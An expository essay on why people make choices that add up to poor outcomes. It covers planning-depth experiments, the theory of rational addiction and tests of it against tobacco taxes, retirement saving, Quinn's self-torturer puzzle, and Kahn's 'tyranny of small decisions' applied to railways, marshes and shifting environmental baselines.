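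Planning is normally hidden, so psychologists have built tasks that make it visible. In one, people move a spider through a web in three steps, and every spot holds a gain or a loss of 5 or 10 points. They see a value only if they click on it and wait three seconds. Each click stands in for a thought, so the researchers could calculate when a person ought to stop. People earned 0.92 points a round less than the best possible score for the number of clicks they made, but 4.94 more than random clicking would have earned. They mostly explored whichever route looked best so far, and they tended to stop once one route was well ahead.

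The researchers then changed where the large gains and losses could occur. When only the first step of each route mattered much, people compared first steps and looked little further. When only the last step did, they followed routes to the end, and if they could click anywhere, they most often started there. Still, they tended to work forward from the present. When every step mattered equally, 92% of their clicks led on from a spot they had already opened, against about 76% under the best strategy, although this hurt their results only slightly. *Have I done enough planning or should I plan more?* (He, Jain and Lieder, 2022) used a similar method and found that people quickly adjust how much they plan to the costs and benefits of planning, and seem to learn this from experience.

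Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, also found that people looked only as far ahead as necessary. Participants had 60 seconds to trace a path on a phone screen that collected every gem in a grid without crossing the same point twice. In some of the 90 puzzles, going to the nearest gem each time worked. In others it led to a dead end, and players had to think up to eight gems ahead. The researchers compared people's first attempts with eight versions of a computer planner, each of which planned a different number of gems ahead. At every level of difficulty, the version that planned just far enough to solve the puzzle matched people's attempts best. The analysis covers the 65 of 160 recruits who tried at least 80 puzzles, so it probably leans towards people who like puzzles.

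People look further ahead with practice. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) studied a game in which two players try to get four pieces in a row on a 4-by-9 board. They fitted a computer model to each person's moves to estimate how many moves ahead the person was looking. The estimate was typically four to six, with the later moves only loosely planned. Over five sessions, 30 players came to look about a quarter of a move further ahead per session and played faster. They also overlooked less, which contributed slightly more to their improvement than looking further ahead did. The same pattern appeared among 1,000 people who played on their phones.

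Another of their experiments bears more directly on whether more thought is worth it. People allowed 20 seconds a move planned further ahead than people allowed 5, but they played no better. The model suggests that the people with more time also overlooked more on the board, which cancelled out the benefit of planning further ahead.

Beginners hardly look ahead at all. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) invented or adapted 121 board games and tested more than 1,000 people on them. In one study, 238 people read the rules of new games and, without playing them, judged how often the first player would win. A program that considered only the next move and simulated about six quick games accounted for 81% of the variation in people's average judgements, nearly all that any model could explain given how much people disagreed.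 A program that searched about five moves deep accounted for 65%. The shallow program examined about one five-hundredth as many positions, and in the games where the researchers could work out the right answers, people's judgements were still a reasonable guide to them.

These experiments are good evidence that people spend their planning effort sensibly on problems lasting a few steps. They are weaker evidence about choices whose effects take decades, because in most of them the person could see the whole problem or learned within minutes whether a plan had worked. People did much worse in Herrnstein's money-machine experiments, where the effects of a choice were spread over the next 20 choices and nobody explained those effects.

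The "plan-until-habit" model that Kuperwajs and colleagues describe helps to explain the difference. In this model, a person thinks a few steps ahead and then uses a value learned from past experience for everything beyond. This resembles Simon's compromise of judging a choice by its immediate payoff and the position it leaves. After a hundred games, a player has a fair idea of what a position is worth. At 25, people have no such experience of being 70, and whatever value they use instead may be badly wrong.

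Thinking ahead also takes more effort for some choices than for others. Working out the lifetime effect of every coffee would waste effort. But a saver who sets up an automatic payment has to think only once, and in the example of the two savers a ten-year delay cost about $105,000. An afternoon of arithmetic is a small effort to avoid that loss. The defender could answer that the saver doesn't know what the afternoon is worth until it is over. That is true, but as in Simon's reply to Stigler, anyone who doesn't know what a longer look would show also cannot know that the short look was the best use of their time.

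### Habits chosen with open eyes

The other defence is that people do look far ahead and are content with the results they foresee. Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, applied this defence to addiction, the hardest case for it. By "rational" they mean that a person follows a consistent plan to get the most satisfaction over a lifetime. They argue that even strong addictions usually meet this standard.

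In the theory of rational addiction, satisfaction depends on what a person consumes now and on a stock built up by past consumption. Each cigarette adds to the stock, which wears off gradually. A larger stock makes a smoker worse off, but it can also make the next cigarette more valuable. A rational smoker counts the full price of a cigarette, which is the shop price plus the money value of the later harm. Someone who smokes anyway has decided that the cigarette is worth the full price.

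Becker and Murphy call a person potentially addicted if consuming more now leads him or her to consume more later. In a simplified version of the theory, this happens when

(ρ + 2d) × g > h

Here ρ is the person's discount rate, d is the rate at which the stock wears off, g is the effect of the stock on the appeal of one more cigarette, and h is how quickly the harm from each addition to the stock grows as the stock builds up. If g = 1, h = 0.5 and d = 0.2, the left side is 0.45 for a person who discounts at 5% a year. That is below 0.5, so the person does not become addicted. At 15% the left side is 0.55, and the same cigarettes are addictive. Impatient people are therefore more prone to harmful addictions, and the same good can be addictive for one person and not for another. Possible addictions include work, jogging and religion as well as drugs.

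In the theory, there is a tipping point if past smoking increases the desire to smoke strongly enough. A person whose stock of past consumption is below that point drifts back to abstaining, while a person just above it smokes more and more until consumption settles at a high level. Two people with the same tastes, facing the same prices, can end up smoking very different amounts because one smoked slightly more at the start. Becker and Murphy use this to explain why few people smoke lightly for long, and why a stressful event such as a divorce can start a lasting addiction. The upward drift doesn't require impatience and can happen even to someone who foresees all of it.

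The theory's notion of rationality is loose, as Becker and Murphy say themselves. It allows any discount rate, so a person who gives the future almost no weight and ignores every later effect still counts as rational. In an early test, *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking* (Chaloupka 1990) found that younger and less educated smokers behaved much more shortsightedly than others. A supporter of the theory can call this a difference in taste, and even high rates of lung disease would not disprove that. To test the theory, researchers need a situation in which someone who looks ahead acts differently from someone who doesn't.

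### Announced tax rises

A future price rise is such a situation. In the theory, people smoke today partly because it makes smoking more rewarding tomorrow. If a tax will raise tomorrow's cigarette prices, the smoker expects to buy fewer cigarettes, so building up the habit is worth less and the smoker cuts down now. A smoker who thinks only about today doesn't cut down until the price goes up.

In 1994 Becker, Murphy and Michael Grossman reported that cigarette sales in US states between 1955 and 1985 were lower when the next year's price was higher. Gruber and Köszegi, in *Is Addiction “Rational”?*, found several faults with this kind of test. Of 160 state tax changes between 1973 and 1996, legislators had passed only 8 as much as a year ahead, so smokers could hardly have known about most of them that early. The data also recorded sales to shops rather than smoking, and sales may rise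 before an expected price increase because people stock up. When Gruber and Köszegi allowed for different long-term trends in different states, the direction of the result reversed.

Their own test used the gap between the month when a state passed a tax rise and the month when it took effect. They measured smoking in each state every month from birth certificates, which have recorded mothers' smoking since 1989 and cover about four million births a year. Smoking fell between the announcement and the price change. Their estimate implies that an announced tax worth 10% of the price cut the number of cigarettes smoked by a little under 2% before it took effect. Sales rose in the same period. After California announced in November 1988 that its tax would rise from 10 to 35 cents in January, monthly sales jumped from 6.7 to 8.7 packs per person and then fell back to about 6.

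Pregnant women are an unusual group of smokers, and other influences on smoking also change around a tax rise. Rees-Jones and Rozema (2023), in *Price Isn't Everything*, used the same kind of birth records to study 150 state tax changes between 1989 and 2009. Around each change they found more news about smoking, more money for anti-smoking programmes, more bans on smoking in public places and more political donations from tobacco companies. Controlling for these factors roughly halved the estimated effect of the tax, and the drop in smoking between the announcement and the tax rise no longer showed up reliably. Smoking fell gradually before the tax rise, with no clear break when the state announced it. Rees-Jones and Rozema conclude that this evidence cannot show that smokers look ahead, but they don't conclude that smokers fail to do so.

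Other signs that smokers think ahead remain, such as Ho's finding that many pass up discounts on a second pack. But the theory also requires smokers to stick to their plans. Gruber and Köszegi built a version in which smokers have present bias, and these smokers also cut down when they learn of a future tax. With their data they could not tell the two versions apart. So even if the announcement effect had held up, it would have ruled out only smokers who never think ahead, and left open whether the others stick to their plans.

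### Whether households save as much as they want

The same defence applies to saving little for retirement. In 2006 the economists John Karl Scholz, Ananth Seshadri and Surachai Khitatrakun calculated how much each of several thousand older American households should have saved, given its past earnings, its pension rights and the risks of illness and long life. Fewer than one in five had less wealth than this target, and most of the shortfalls were small.

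The target depends on what the researchers assume people want. Alicia Munnell and colleagues at Boston College later asked why other studies find so many more households unprepared, and found that much of the gap came from two assumptions in the optimal-saving research. It assumed that parents spend less once their children leave home, and that retired people are content to let their spending fall with age. Reaching the target also doesn't prove that a household planned, because much of American households' saving happens through Social Security and employers' pensions, even for those that never think about it.

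Calculations of this kind also tend to give everyone the same discount rate, though households may differ a great deal. *The Cross-Section of Household Preferences* (Calvet, Campbell and colleagues, *Journal of Finance*, 2026) estimates Swedish households' preferences from the wealth they built up and the investments they chose. In the working-paper version, the median discount rate is 4.08% a year, with a standard deviation of 7.31 percentage points and a long tail of very impatient households. Willingness to take risks varies much less. At 4.08%, a benefit 30 years away counts for about 30% as much as the same benefit today. At 11.4%, one standard deviation higher, it counts for less than 4% as much. If these are true preferences, a household with the higher rate may be right, by its own standards, to retire with very little.

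The estimates rest on records of 298,646 households from 1999 to 2007, as Nordqvist (2026) reports in *Household saving study finds large differences in how people value the future*. The sample consisted of middle-aged households that held risky investments outside their pensions, so it leaves out many of the people with the least savings. Gabaix and Laibson's proof brings out a deeper difficulty with the Swedish study, which inferred preferences from wealth. A household that didn't understand compound interest, or kept putting off a decision, would also end up with little wealth, and the calculation would record it as impatient. The study therefore shows that households act as if they differ greatly in how much they value the future. Experiments in which people see the total before they choose are a more direct way to test whether they really do.

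### Regret and broken plans

Many people say they regret how little they saved or how long they smoked. Both defences are consistent with such regret. The driver can regret hitting the pothole even though it was right to drive on. A rational addict can also have regrets. A smoker who discounted the future heavily at 20 is left at 50 with the stock built up since then, and would gladly be rid of it. Someone pushed past the tipping point by a divorce may wish the divorce had never happened and still prefer, as things are, to smoke.

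Changes of plan are harder for this view to explain. People with blurred forecasts change their plans only because they have come to see something more clearly, so they have no reason to restrict their own future choices. Gabaix and Laibson say this fits the evidence, since few products exist purely to restrict the buyer, most experiments find only a weak demand for such restrictions, and people who get forced saving from a mortgage took it out to buy a house. But Augenblick and colleagues did find some demand among the more present-biased people in their work experiment. The blurred-forecast model can't explain that demand, so Gabaix and Laibson would have to say that these people also have a self-control problem.

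A rational addict who expects to quit should do so unless they learn something new. Gruber and Köszegi cite figures showing that 56% of American high-school seniors who smoked said they would not be smoking in five years, but only 31% of that group had stopped by then. Among those who smoked more than a pack a day, the ones who expected to quit were as likely to be smoking five years later (74%) as the ones who expected to continue (72%). In 1993, 38 million of America's 46 million adult smokers had tried to stop, the average smoker tried about every eight and a half months, and more than half of serious attempts failed within a week.

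A defender of the theory can say that smokers are learning how hard it is to quit, or trying again in case it is easy this time. This is plausible for the teenagers, since few had much experience of quitting. Gruber and Köszegi find it implausible for adults, who would have to be learning extraordinarily slowly.

If Becker and Murphy are right, smokers have already weighed the harm to themselves, and only the harm to other people justifies a tax. Gruber and Köszegi put the harm that smokers do to their later selves at about $30 a pack, roughly a hundred times their estimate of the harm to others. They calculate that even if smokers are only modestly inconsistent, the best tax is at least a dollar a pack higher than the theory of rational addiction recommends.

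## The view that every step can be reasonable and the sequence still bad

People who look only a short way ahead, or who accept the results of their habits, may have nothing to correct. Some philosophers think a person with full information, steady tastes and plenty of self-control can also have nothing to correct at any step, and still end up in a situation he or she would pay to get out of. If they are right, a bad overall result does not prove that any of the choices behind it was a mistake.

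### The self-torturer

The standard case comes from the philosopher Warren Quinn's *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990). A man agrees to wear a medical device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000, and he cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings. Each week he may try any settings he likes, after which the dial goes back to where it was. He then either leaves it there or turns it up by one, and he receives $10,000 each time he turns it up. He can never turn it down.

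At setting 1,000 he has $10 million and is in so much pain that he would give back all the money to return to 0. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, adds that this can be true even if the pain at any one moment is not extreme, because it will last for the rest of his life.

Suppose the dial is at 412. Setting 413 feels the same and pays $10,000 more, so he prefers 413. The same reasoning applies at every setting below 1,000, so he prefers each setting to the one before it, and yet he prefers 0 to 1,000. These preferences are cyclic. They leave him with no best setting, because at any setting below 1,000 he would rather go one higher, and at 1,000 he would rather have stayed at 0.

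The earlier explanations do not fit him. The money grows by equal amounts, so he has no compounding to misjudge. He knows from his weekly trials what every setting feels like. Present bias does not explain his choices, since he would make the same choice about a turn of the dial next year. Quinn also specified that the man has the willpower to stop. Narrow bracketing comes closest, but he could look at all 1,001 settings together, see that 1,000 is terrible, and still prefer 301 to 300.

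Portmore gives an everyday example in *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, a smoker who plans to quit. For every possible last cigarette, she would rather quit after it than before it, yet she would rather quit now than never. White passes a doughnut shop on his way to the train and can truthfully tell himself that one doughnut will make practically no difference to his weight, his health or his bank account, however many he has eaten. One more page won't ruin a night's sleep, and one more day off won't stop anyone from finishing a book. In these cases no single act decides the outcome, so it is hard to say which one to refuse.

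### Whether the preferences contain a mistake

Economists normally treat cyclic preferences as irrational, usually because a trader could lead someone who has them around the cycle again and again, charging a little at each step. The philosopher Andreou points out that the self-torturer cannot be exploited this way, since his dial only goes up.

A simple calculation gives a better reason to doubt that every turn is reasonable. Suppose the man in Quinn's story thinks the pain at setting 1,000 is as bad as losing $12 million. Each of the thousand turns then does him $12,000 worth of harm on average and pays him $10,000, so some of them must leave him worse off. Quinn's supporters can answer that the calculation assigns a dollar value to the extra pain of each turn, but the man feels no extra pain from any single turn.

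Voorhoeve and Binmore (2005), in *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making*, argue that this part of the story contradicts itself. They imagine a woman, Alice, who spends the trial period noting how she feels at each setting, in terms such as "no discomfort" and "mild pain". She may describe the same setting differently on different occasions, so her notes show how often she uses each description at each setting. If these frequencies were always identical at neighbouring settings, 1 would feel like 0, 2 would feel like 1, and Alice would feel no discomfort at 1,000. At least one turn must therefore make a difference, however small the turns are. Similarly, a meter that registers only whole kilovolts misses most small increases, but its reading changes at some point if the voltage keeps rising.

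In Voorhoeve and Binmore's example, Alice feels slight discomfort 18% of the time at setting 10 and 19% of the time at setting 11. She has to decide whether $10,000 is worth one more percentage point of slight discomfort, and there is no reason to expect the same answer at every setting. Voorhoeve and Binmore also explain why turning the dial might seem painless. Two settings may feel alike when she switches back and forth between them but different when she reaches each from 0, or her memory of one may blend into her experience of the next.

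The puzzle remains even if each turn hurts very slightly, because many people would accept a tiny increase in pain for $10,000 every time. Voorhoeve and Binmore think such people use a shortcut called similarity-based choice, in which a person ignores any feature on which two options look alike and decides on the rest. Suppose three job applicants score 2, 3 and 4 for intelligence and 6, 4 and 2 for experience. An employer ignores one-point differences and, if two applicants differ by more than that on both scores, chooses the more intelligent one. She prefers the first applicant to the second and the second to the third because of their experience, but the third to the first because of his intelligence. The psychologist Amos Tversky got people in experiments to choose in circles like this, and when he told them, they typically thought they had made a mistake.

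Voorhoeve and Binmore propose comparing every setting with the same distant one. Alice might find that she would need to be paid $60,000 to stay at 0 instead of moving to 11, and that she would pay $50,000 to stay at 0 instead of moving to 749. Setting 11 is then worth $60,000 to her and setting 749 is worth −$50,000. If she ranks all the settings by these values, her preferences cannot be circular, and she should stop at the setting with the highest value.

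The method gives her a stopping point, but it less clearly shows that her step-by-step preferences are wrong. Suppose her best setting is 300, and someone offers her a single choice, for life, between 300 with $3,000,000 and 301 with $3,010,000. Voorhoeve and Binmore have to say that taking 301 would be a mistake. Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, deny that any one-off choice of this kind would be irrational, and much of the dispute is about whether they are right.

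Tenenbaum and Raffman raise two objections to the argument from frequencies, which Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy had already made in 1997. The first is that Alice may care only about how she feels now, and the words she would use on other occasions do not show that she feels a difference now. The second uses the example of a smoker for whom each cigarette has the same small, independent chance of causing cancer. If the chance is one in a million, smoking 20 cigarettes a day for 40 years comes to 292,000 cigarettes and a risk of about 25%. The smoker thinks each cigarette is worth its tiny risk, but that all of them together are not worth the disease. Because every choice is the same as the last, the trade-off does not get worse at any point.

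An economist can tell this smoker that if 292,000 identical cigarettes are not worth the risk, then the average one isn't either, so the smoker should have none. This advice is consistent, but it rules out smoking for a few years and then stopping, which many people would call a reasonable compromise.

In *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, Elson defends the economists' theory by comparing the puzzle to the paradox of the heap. Taking one grain from a heap of sand always seems to leave a heap, yet anyone who keeps going will be left with five grains, which are not a heap. Most philosophers agree that "one grain never matters" must be false somewhere, although nobody can say where. Elson thinks "one more setting is always worth $10,000" is false in the same way.

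In Elson's model, each turn adds 5 units of satisfaction from money, and the pain at setting n is roughly 1.333 to the power of n. The tenth turn is worth taking because it adds only about 4.4 units of pain, but the eleventh adds about 5.9. From setting 16 on, the man would be better off at 0. These numbers would be imprecise for a real person. Elson's account still implies that there is a turn to refuse, but it does not help the self-torturer find it.

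### Going all the way to 1,000

Duncan MacIntosh argued in 2010 that if the man's preferences really are cyclic, he should act on them and go on to 1,000. As Andreou reports it, MacIntosh's reasoning is that at every setting the man would do worse by staying than by moving, and that a move never leaves him worse off than he was just before. This is true of each move, but it justifies the whole series only if each setting has to be compared with just the one before it, and at 1,000 the man himself would give $10 million to be back at 0.

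Andreou disagrees with MacIntosh, but she also thinks people usually misdescribe the puzzle. They say that a series of rational choices leads the man to an option that serves his preferences worse than the one he started with. But because his preferences are cyclic, every setting serves them worse than some other setting, so the same complaint applies to 300 and to 1,000. He also can't say that 1,000 comes last in his ranking, because a cyclic ranking has no last place.

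Her solution is that people judge options one at a time as well as in pairs. Judged alone, setting 1,000 is terrible, while setting 300, with $3 million and perhaps modest pain, may be very good. In her view, a rational person avoids ending up in a needlessly low category, even if that means stopping when he would prefer the next setting. He doesn't have to find the exact border between good and bad, as long as he stops well before it.

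Andreou's solution explains better than MacIntosh's why setting 1,000 is a disaster. But the categories already put the settings in a rough order, and Voorhoeve and Binmore could say that anyone who trusts that order has a reason to doubt the preferences that conflict with it. Andreou's solution requires both the categories and the preferences to be sound.

### Whether a plan made in advance still binds

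Quinn thought the man should choose a reasonable stopping point before he starts and keep to it. To find one, he can compare settings far enough apart to feel different, such as 0, 50 and 100. The philosopher Erik Carlson suggested planning to stop at the highest setting in such a series that the man prefers to every lower one. If he prefers 300 to every lower setting, but finds each setting from 350 up worse than some lower one, he should plan to stop at 300.

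When he reaches 300, he will prefer 301, and he could move there and stop. Quinn held that he still may not move, because a reasonable plan binds a person who correctly foresaw all the later facts, including his own later preferences. Philosophers call sticking to such a plan resolute choice. It conflicts with the usual theory of rationality, under which it is irrational to turn down an option one prefers, all things considered.

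Critics ask why a plan should have this authority. The man always knew that he would prefer 301, and making a plan has not made 301 any worse. Tenenbaum and Raffman imagine someone who plans to stop at 25, changes her mind when she gets there, moves to 26 and stops. They see no grounds for calling her irrational. The philosopher Michael Bratman replies that the self-torturer should expect to regret breaking the plan, because keeping to it is his best chance of avoiding a slide into terrible pain, much as Ainslie's dieter treats one éclair as a sign of more to come. But Bratman's prediction is wrong if she does stop at 26, since she is then $10,000 richer and feels no worse.

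Portmore tries to defend resolute choice without such predictions. In his example, Quintin has resolved to stop at 50. Portmore accepts that Quintin would be better off at 51, and even that he should take a pill that would make his hand slip on the dial. But Quintin can reach 51 on purpose only by reopening his resolution because of the very temptation he made it to resist. Portmore thinks this is an improper response to Quintin's reasons unless something relevant has changed, and that nobody ought to do what they can do only by responding improperly to their reasons.

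Portmore admits that his main reason for this rule is that it seems intuitive, which won't persuade anyone who finds moving to 51 just as sensible. The rule also covers fewer cases than it may seem to. Andreou had objected to a broader version with an example in which one person books a yoga retreat for another, who would rather spend the time on her dissertation. Even if they are the same person at different times, it is hard to call the later one irrational for cancelling. Portmore agrees, because her ranking of the retreat and the dissertation has changed, while the self-torturer's ranking never does. By the same logic, the rule might not apply to people with present bias, whose rankings change when the time to act arrives.

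White has a more general objection. Suppose the man makes no plan, assumes he will stop before the pain gets too bad, and ends up at 1,000. He has gone wrong somewhere, but he has not broken any resolution. Portmore answers that he was required to make one and went wrong every week he advanced without it. White had already considered a similar answer and objected that someone who makes no plan but happens to stop in time avoids the main thing that was irrational about going to 1,000, so the failure to plan can't be that main thing.

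White therefore doesn't require the man to have made a plan. The man may take a step only if it could have been part of a plan that was reasonable for him to adopt at the start. At setting 300, this means comparing 301 with every setting he has passed, including those he can't go back to, which looks like the sunk cost fallacy.

White's defence uses the example of a promise to bring home some milk. If the nearest shop closes early, that may be a good enough excuse for not buying any. If it closes while you are in the pub, you have to make the longer trip to a late shop, although the trip is just as inconvenient in both cases. This is because you are answerable for the whole evening. In the same way, the self-torturer is answerable for going from 0 to 301.

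Portmore replies that a man at 900 may not care whether a step fits a plan he might once have made, and if so, none of his preferences gives him a reason to follow the rule. White's rule is also hard to apply to someone who has already gone too far. White admits that there may be no way to say whether it would have been more unreasonable to plan on reaching 998 or 999, in which case the original plans no longer matter. He leaves open whether the man could apply the rule again from a later date. Someone who has smoked for 20 years would need to do that, since the plans worth considering at 18 are no longer available.

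### Projects with no definite finish

Tenenbaum and Raffman think a whole pattern of choices can be irrational even when no single choice in it is wrong. Many of our aims are what they call vague projects, which have no definite point of completion. To write a book, you have to write on many days, but you don't have to write on any particular day. If you take every day off, you will fail to write the book without having made a wrong choice on any of those days.

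On this account, a person with a vague project has to do enough to complete it, and may sometimes work on it even when something else would be better that day. A writer may turn down a pleasant day off that would do no noticeable harm to the book. The self-torturer's project is a life without much pain, so he may refuse the money at setting 300 or at 340, but he must refuse it at some point. This account probably describes how most people write books or stay fit better than any rule that sets an exact stopping point.

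White thinks the account doesn't explain when the permission applies. If a nearby nuclear plant were leaking radiation and you could write your article just as easily at home, it would be absurd to stay in the office, even though writing there is the kind of act that finishing the article requires. Tenenbaum and Raffman accept that the permission has limits, but say little about them. One natural limit is that you may not pass up a large gain for one project when doing so makes no noticeable difference to any other. That limit would require you to leave the office, but it would also require the self-torturer to take the $10,000 every time.

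Others doubt that people's aims are vague in this way. According to *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016), our interest in avoiding pain is a matter of degree, and it would be strange for an author to aim for a book that meets some vague level of "good enough". If a better book is always worth more, an author can weigh each extra week of work against what it adds.

Elson accepts that some projects are vague but does not think they refute the ordinary theory. He uses Richard Tuck's example of a shepherd who wants to build a cairn, a pile of stones that will guide him in the hills. One stone never seems to make the difference, so the shepherd can always put off starting. In Elson's exact version of the case, the shepherd needs 15 stones, each takes half an hour to move, and he has ten hours until dark. The cairn is worth 200 units to him, and moving each stone means giving up television worth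 4 units. He should watch television for two and a half hours and then start, which leaves him 140 units better off. If nobody can say how many stones make a cairn, the best time to start is vague too, but Elson sees no reason to give up the calculation. Tenenbaum still rejects this kind of answer in *Rational Powers in Action III*, using the example of how long he can listen to the radio without spoiling his baking.

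Whichever of them is right, Elson's comparison shows a difference that matters in everyday life. Once it is too late to build a cairn, the shepherd might as well watch television, because half a cairn is worth nothing to him. The self-torturer who has gone too far should still stop, because every further turn makes things worse. Smoking and saving are more like the self-torturer's dial. Someone who has passed up many chances to quit or save still gains by taking the next one, though "it's too late now" may feel as convincing to them as it does to the shepherd.

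### When choosing stage by stage is safe

In *Extending Games beyond the Finite Horizon*, Sakahara and Sato (2025) study the same problem mathematically. They ask when someone who faces the same decision many times can just repeat the choice that is best for one round. One of their conditions is weak separability, which requires that if one option is at least as good as another in a single round, replacing the second with the first in any round of a long sequence, without changing the other rounds, never makes the sequence worse.

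Besides being weakly separable, preferences must be transitive over very long chains, so that if each sequence is at least as good as the one before it, the last is at least as good as the first. When a choice can end the sequence early, preferences must also meet a condition on how people compare sequences of different lengths. Together these conditions guarantee that repeating the best single choice works. Someone whose preferences don't meet them may still do well by choosing this way.

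The "lifestyle disease" example violates separability. In each period, a person can eat or avoid a food that gives 1 unit of pleasure and, much later, causes 2 units of harm. In a single period, eating it is better because the period ends before the harm arrives. In a long life, eating it once is worse than always avoiding it.

Suppose the harm arrives after 30 years and the person makes one such choice a year for 50 years. Eating the food every time gives 50 units of pleasure and 40 of harm, a net gain of 10. Avoiding it for 20 years and then eating it for 30 gives a net gain of 30, because the person dies before any of the harm arrives. Sakahara and Sato find the same pattern when the number of periods is too large for the person to grasp. Someone who does not discount the future can do best by avoiding the food until near the end and then eating it. Someone who does discount always eats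 it, because the discounted value of the distant harm shrinks to nothing. In the 50-year example, a discount rate above about 2.3% a year is enough to make the person eat it every time.

The self-torturer's preferences are separable, because whatever he does in the other weeks, he prefers the life with one more turn of the dial. But they violate transitivity, because a thousand improvements in a row leave him worse off than when he began. Sakahara and Sato describe the same effect with fractions. If T is a huge number, 1/T looks the same as 0, 2/T looks the same as 1/T, and so on up to 1, which looks nothing like 0.

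These two failures need different remedies. The eater can count the later harm against each meal and then safely decide one meal at a time. This harm is the internality that Herrnstein's meliorator leaves out. The self-torturer already counts everything he feels. He can safely decide one turn at a time only if he accepts that some turn is not worth $10,000. Voorhoeve and Binmore believe there is such a turn, but Quinn denied it.

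## The view that the fault lies in how decisions are divided up

The self-torturer can see every setting on the dial before he turns it. In many real cases nobody ever considers the whole range of options, because the large question is split into smaller ones that are decided by different people or on different days. People may then make each decision sensibly and still get a result that most of them would have voted against.

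### The Ithaca railway

In the 1950s a passenger railway served Ithaca, New York, in all weather, but it was slow and uncomfortable, so people went by car, bus or plane when they could. According to Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016), the line earned too little to continue, and commuters were dismayed when it closed in May 1959. Alfred Kahn, an economist at Cornell University in Ithaca, used the closure in a 1966 essay to explain what he called the tyranny of small decisions.

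Suppose 10,000 residents each take the train twice a year at $8 a ticket, and the line costs $250,000 a year to run. Ticket sales bring in $160,000, so the railway closes the line. But if each resident would have paid up to $30 a year to have a train in a snowstorm, charging them $25 each would have covered the cost and left everyone better off than with no train. Residents never had the chance to accept that charge. They could choose only how to travel on a given day, and each extra ticket would have added $8 towards a shortfall of $90,000.

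Kahn traced the problem to the size, scope and time span of the travellers' choices. One trip is too small to affect the railway's survival, so a traveller has no reason to think about that when choosing between train and plane. The choice is only about how to make a single journey, not whether to keep the train. It also covers only one day, whereas the railway's decision was permanent. People who fly assume that the train will still be there next time, but each flight counts in favour of ending the service. Kahn's general claim was that when a hundred consumers each make a choice in the market, the same hundred might have voted against the combined result.

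To test whether this had happened in Ithaca, Kahn suggested that residents ask themselves how much they would pledge each year in prepaid tickets to keep the train. If they would pledge more than they had been spending, the closure was to that extent a market failure. He tried the test only on himself. The test also leaves out the cost of the line. Pledges of $20 each would have totaled $200,000, more than residents spent on tickets, but closing the line would still have been the right decision given its cost.

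### Marshes and shifting baselines

The ecologist Odum (1982), in *Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions*, applied Kahn's idea to the environment. Between 1950 and 1970, Connecticut and Massachusetts lost almost half of their coastal marshland. Nobody planned this loss, which happened as people converted hundreds of small tracts one at a time. No higher authority decided how much marsh to keep. If each of 500 tracts was a thousandth of the marsh, each decision removed only 0.1% of it. Odum thought the public would probably have chosen to preserve the marshes if anyone had asked, though he cited no survey.

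Slow losses can also change what people compare the present with. In 1995 Daniel Pauly argued that each generation of fisheries scientists treated the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal and measured losses from there. He called this shifting baseline syndrome. If stocks fall by a fifth in each generation, each of four successive generations sees a 20% loss, but by the end 59% of the original fish have gone. Even a vote on the total might then go wrong, because voters would measure the loss from an already depleted stock.

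Soga and Gaston (2024), in *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome*, reviewed 73 studies that compared how people of different ages see the environment. Older people had the higher baseline on 55 of the 64 measures with a clear direction. The pattern was more consistent for natural resources, mainly fish (22 of 23), than for climate (24 of 31). In Italy, the youngest fishers considered over 80% fewer seabed species depleted than the oldest did, while some other studies found almost no difference between generations.

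This evidence is weaker than the count makes it look. Soga and Gaston did not take into account the size or statistical significance of the results, and they suspect that fisheries researchers did not publish some studies that found no clear difference by age. Every study surveyed people of different ages at a single time, so none can show that a population's idea of normal falls over the decades. In some, people reported how much the environment had changed, and a 60-year-old who reports more change than a 25-year-old may have seen more of it. The 25-year-old is mistaken only if they assume that the change they have seen is all that has occurred.

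A better test is to check people's beliefs against records. Gao, zu Ermgassen and colleagues (2025) did this in *Addressing environmental misperceptions for nature recovery*, with a survey of 1,018 people in a new district of Harbin, in north-eastern China. The local river had 79 species of fish in the 1970s, 34 in 2000 and 64 in 2020, after the water became cleaner and restocking began. Someone who arrived in 2000 has seen the number nearly double, while someone who remembers the 1970s can see that it is still 15 below the earlier count. In most cases, contact with nature did not by itself improve people's understanding of it, but those who took more interest in local nature or spent longer on each visit tended to understand it better.

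### Externalities and failures of foresight

Kahn's and Odum's cases mix two problems. One is the ordinary externality, a harm to other people. The other is a failure of foresight, in which people would choose differently if they saw what their choices add up to.

*Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) describes an externality in which nobody lacks foresight. Many fishermen share a large lake, and each can catch more by not holding back, although this lowers the total catch by much more than he gains. Suppose there are 100 fishermen, and each one who doesn't hold back catches 10 extra fish but reduces every other man's catch by one. If they all do it, each gains 10 fish and loses 99. A fisherman who understands this still catches more by not holding back, whatever the others do, so showing him a graph of the total catch won't change what he does unless he cares about the others.

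If a single family owned the lake and overfished it one day at a time, it would bear the whole loss, and the graph might be enough to make it stop. The Ithaca railway is more like the lake shared by many fishermen. A resident who foresaw the closure would still have had no reason to buy an $8 ticket for a worse journey, because nearly all the benefit of keeping the train would have gone to other people. Foresight could have helped only if it had led residents to organise, for example by selling subscriptions.

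A person who ends up with a small pension can be compared to a town of travellers, with a different self deciding each year. The comparison fits the idea of an internality, which treats harm to a later self much like harm to someone else. Parfit makes a similar comparison with what he calls intertemporal dilemmas, in which people who always do what best serves their present aims may achieve less of what they want over a lifetime than if they had considered all their aims together.

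Comparing savers with railway travellers is misleading about how much one choice matters. A traveller is nearly right to think that one ticket makes no difference to whether a railway survives, but a saver would be wrong to think the same of one deposit, because the saver receives everything it grows into. A saver can also set up an automatic payment without anyone's consent, while a town has to reach an agreement and enforce it. The town's residents can, however, bargain with each other, whereas a 70-year-old cannot go back and bargain with their 30-year-old self, who didn't save.

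### Harms too small to notice

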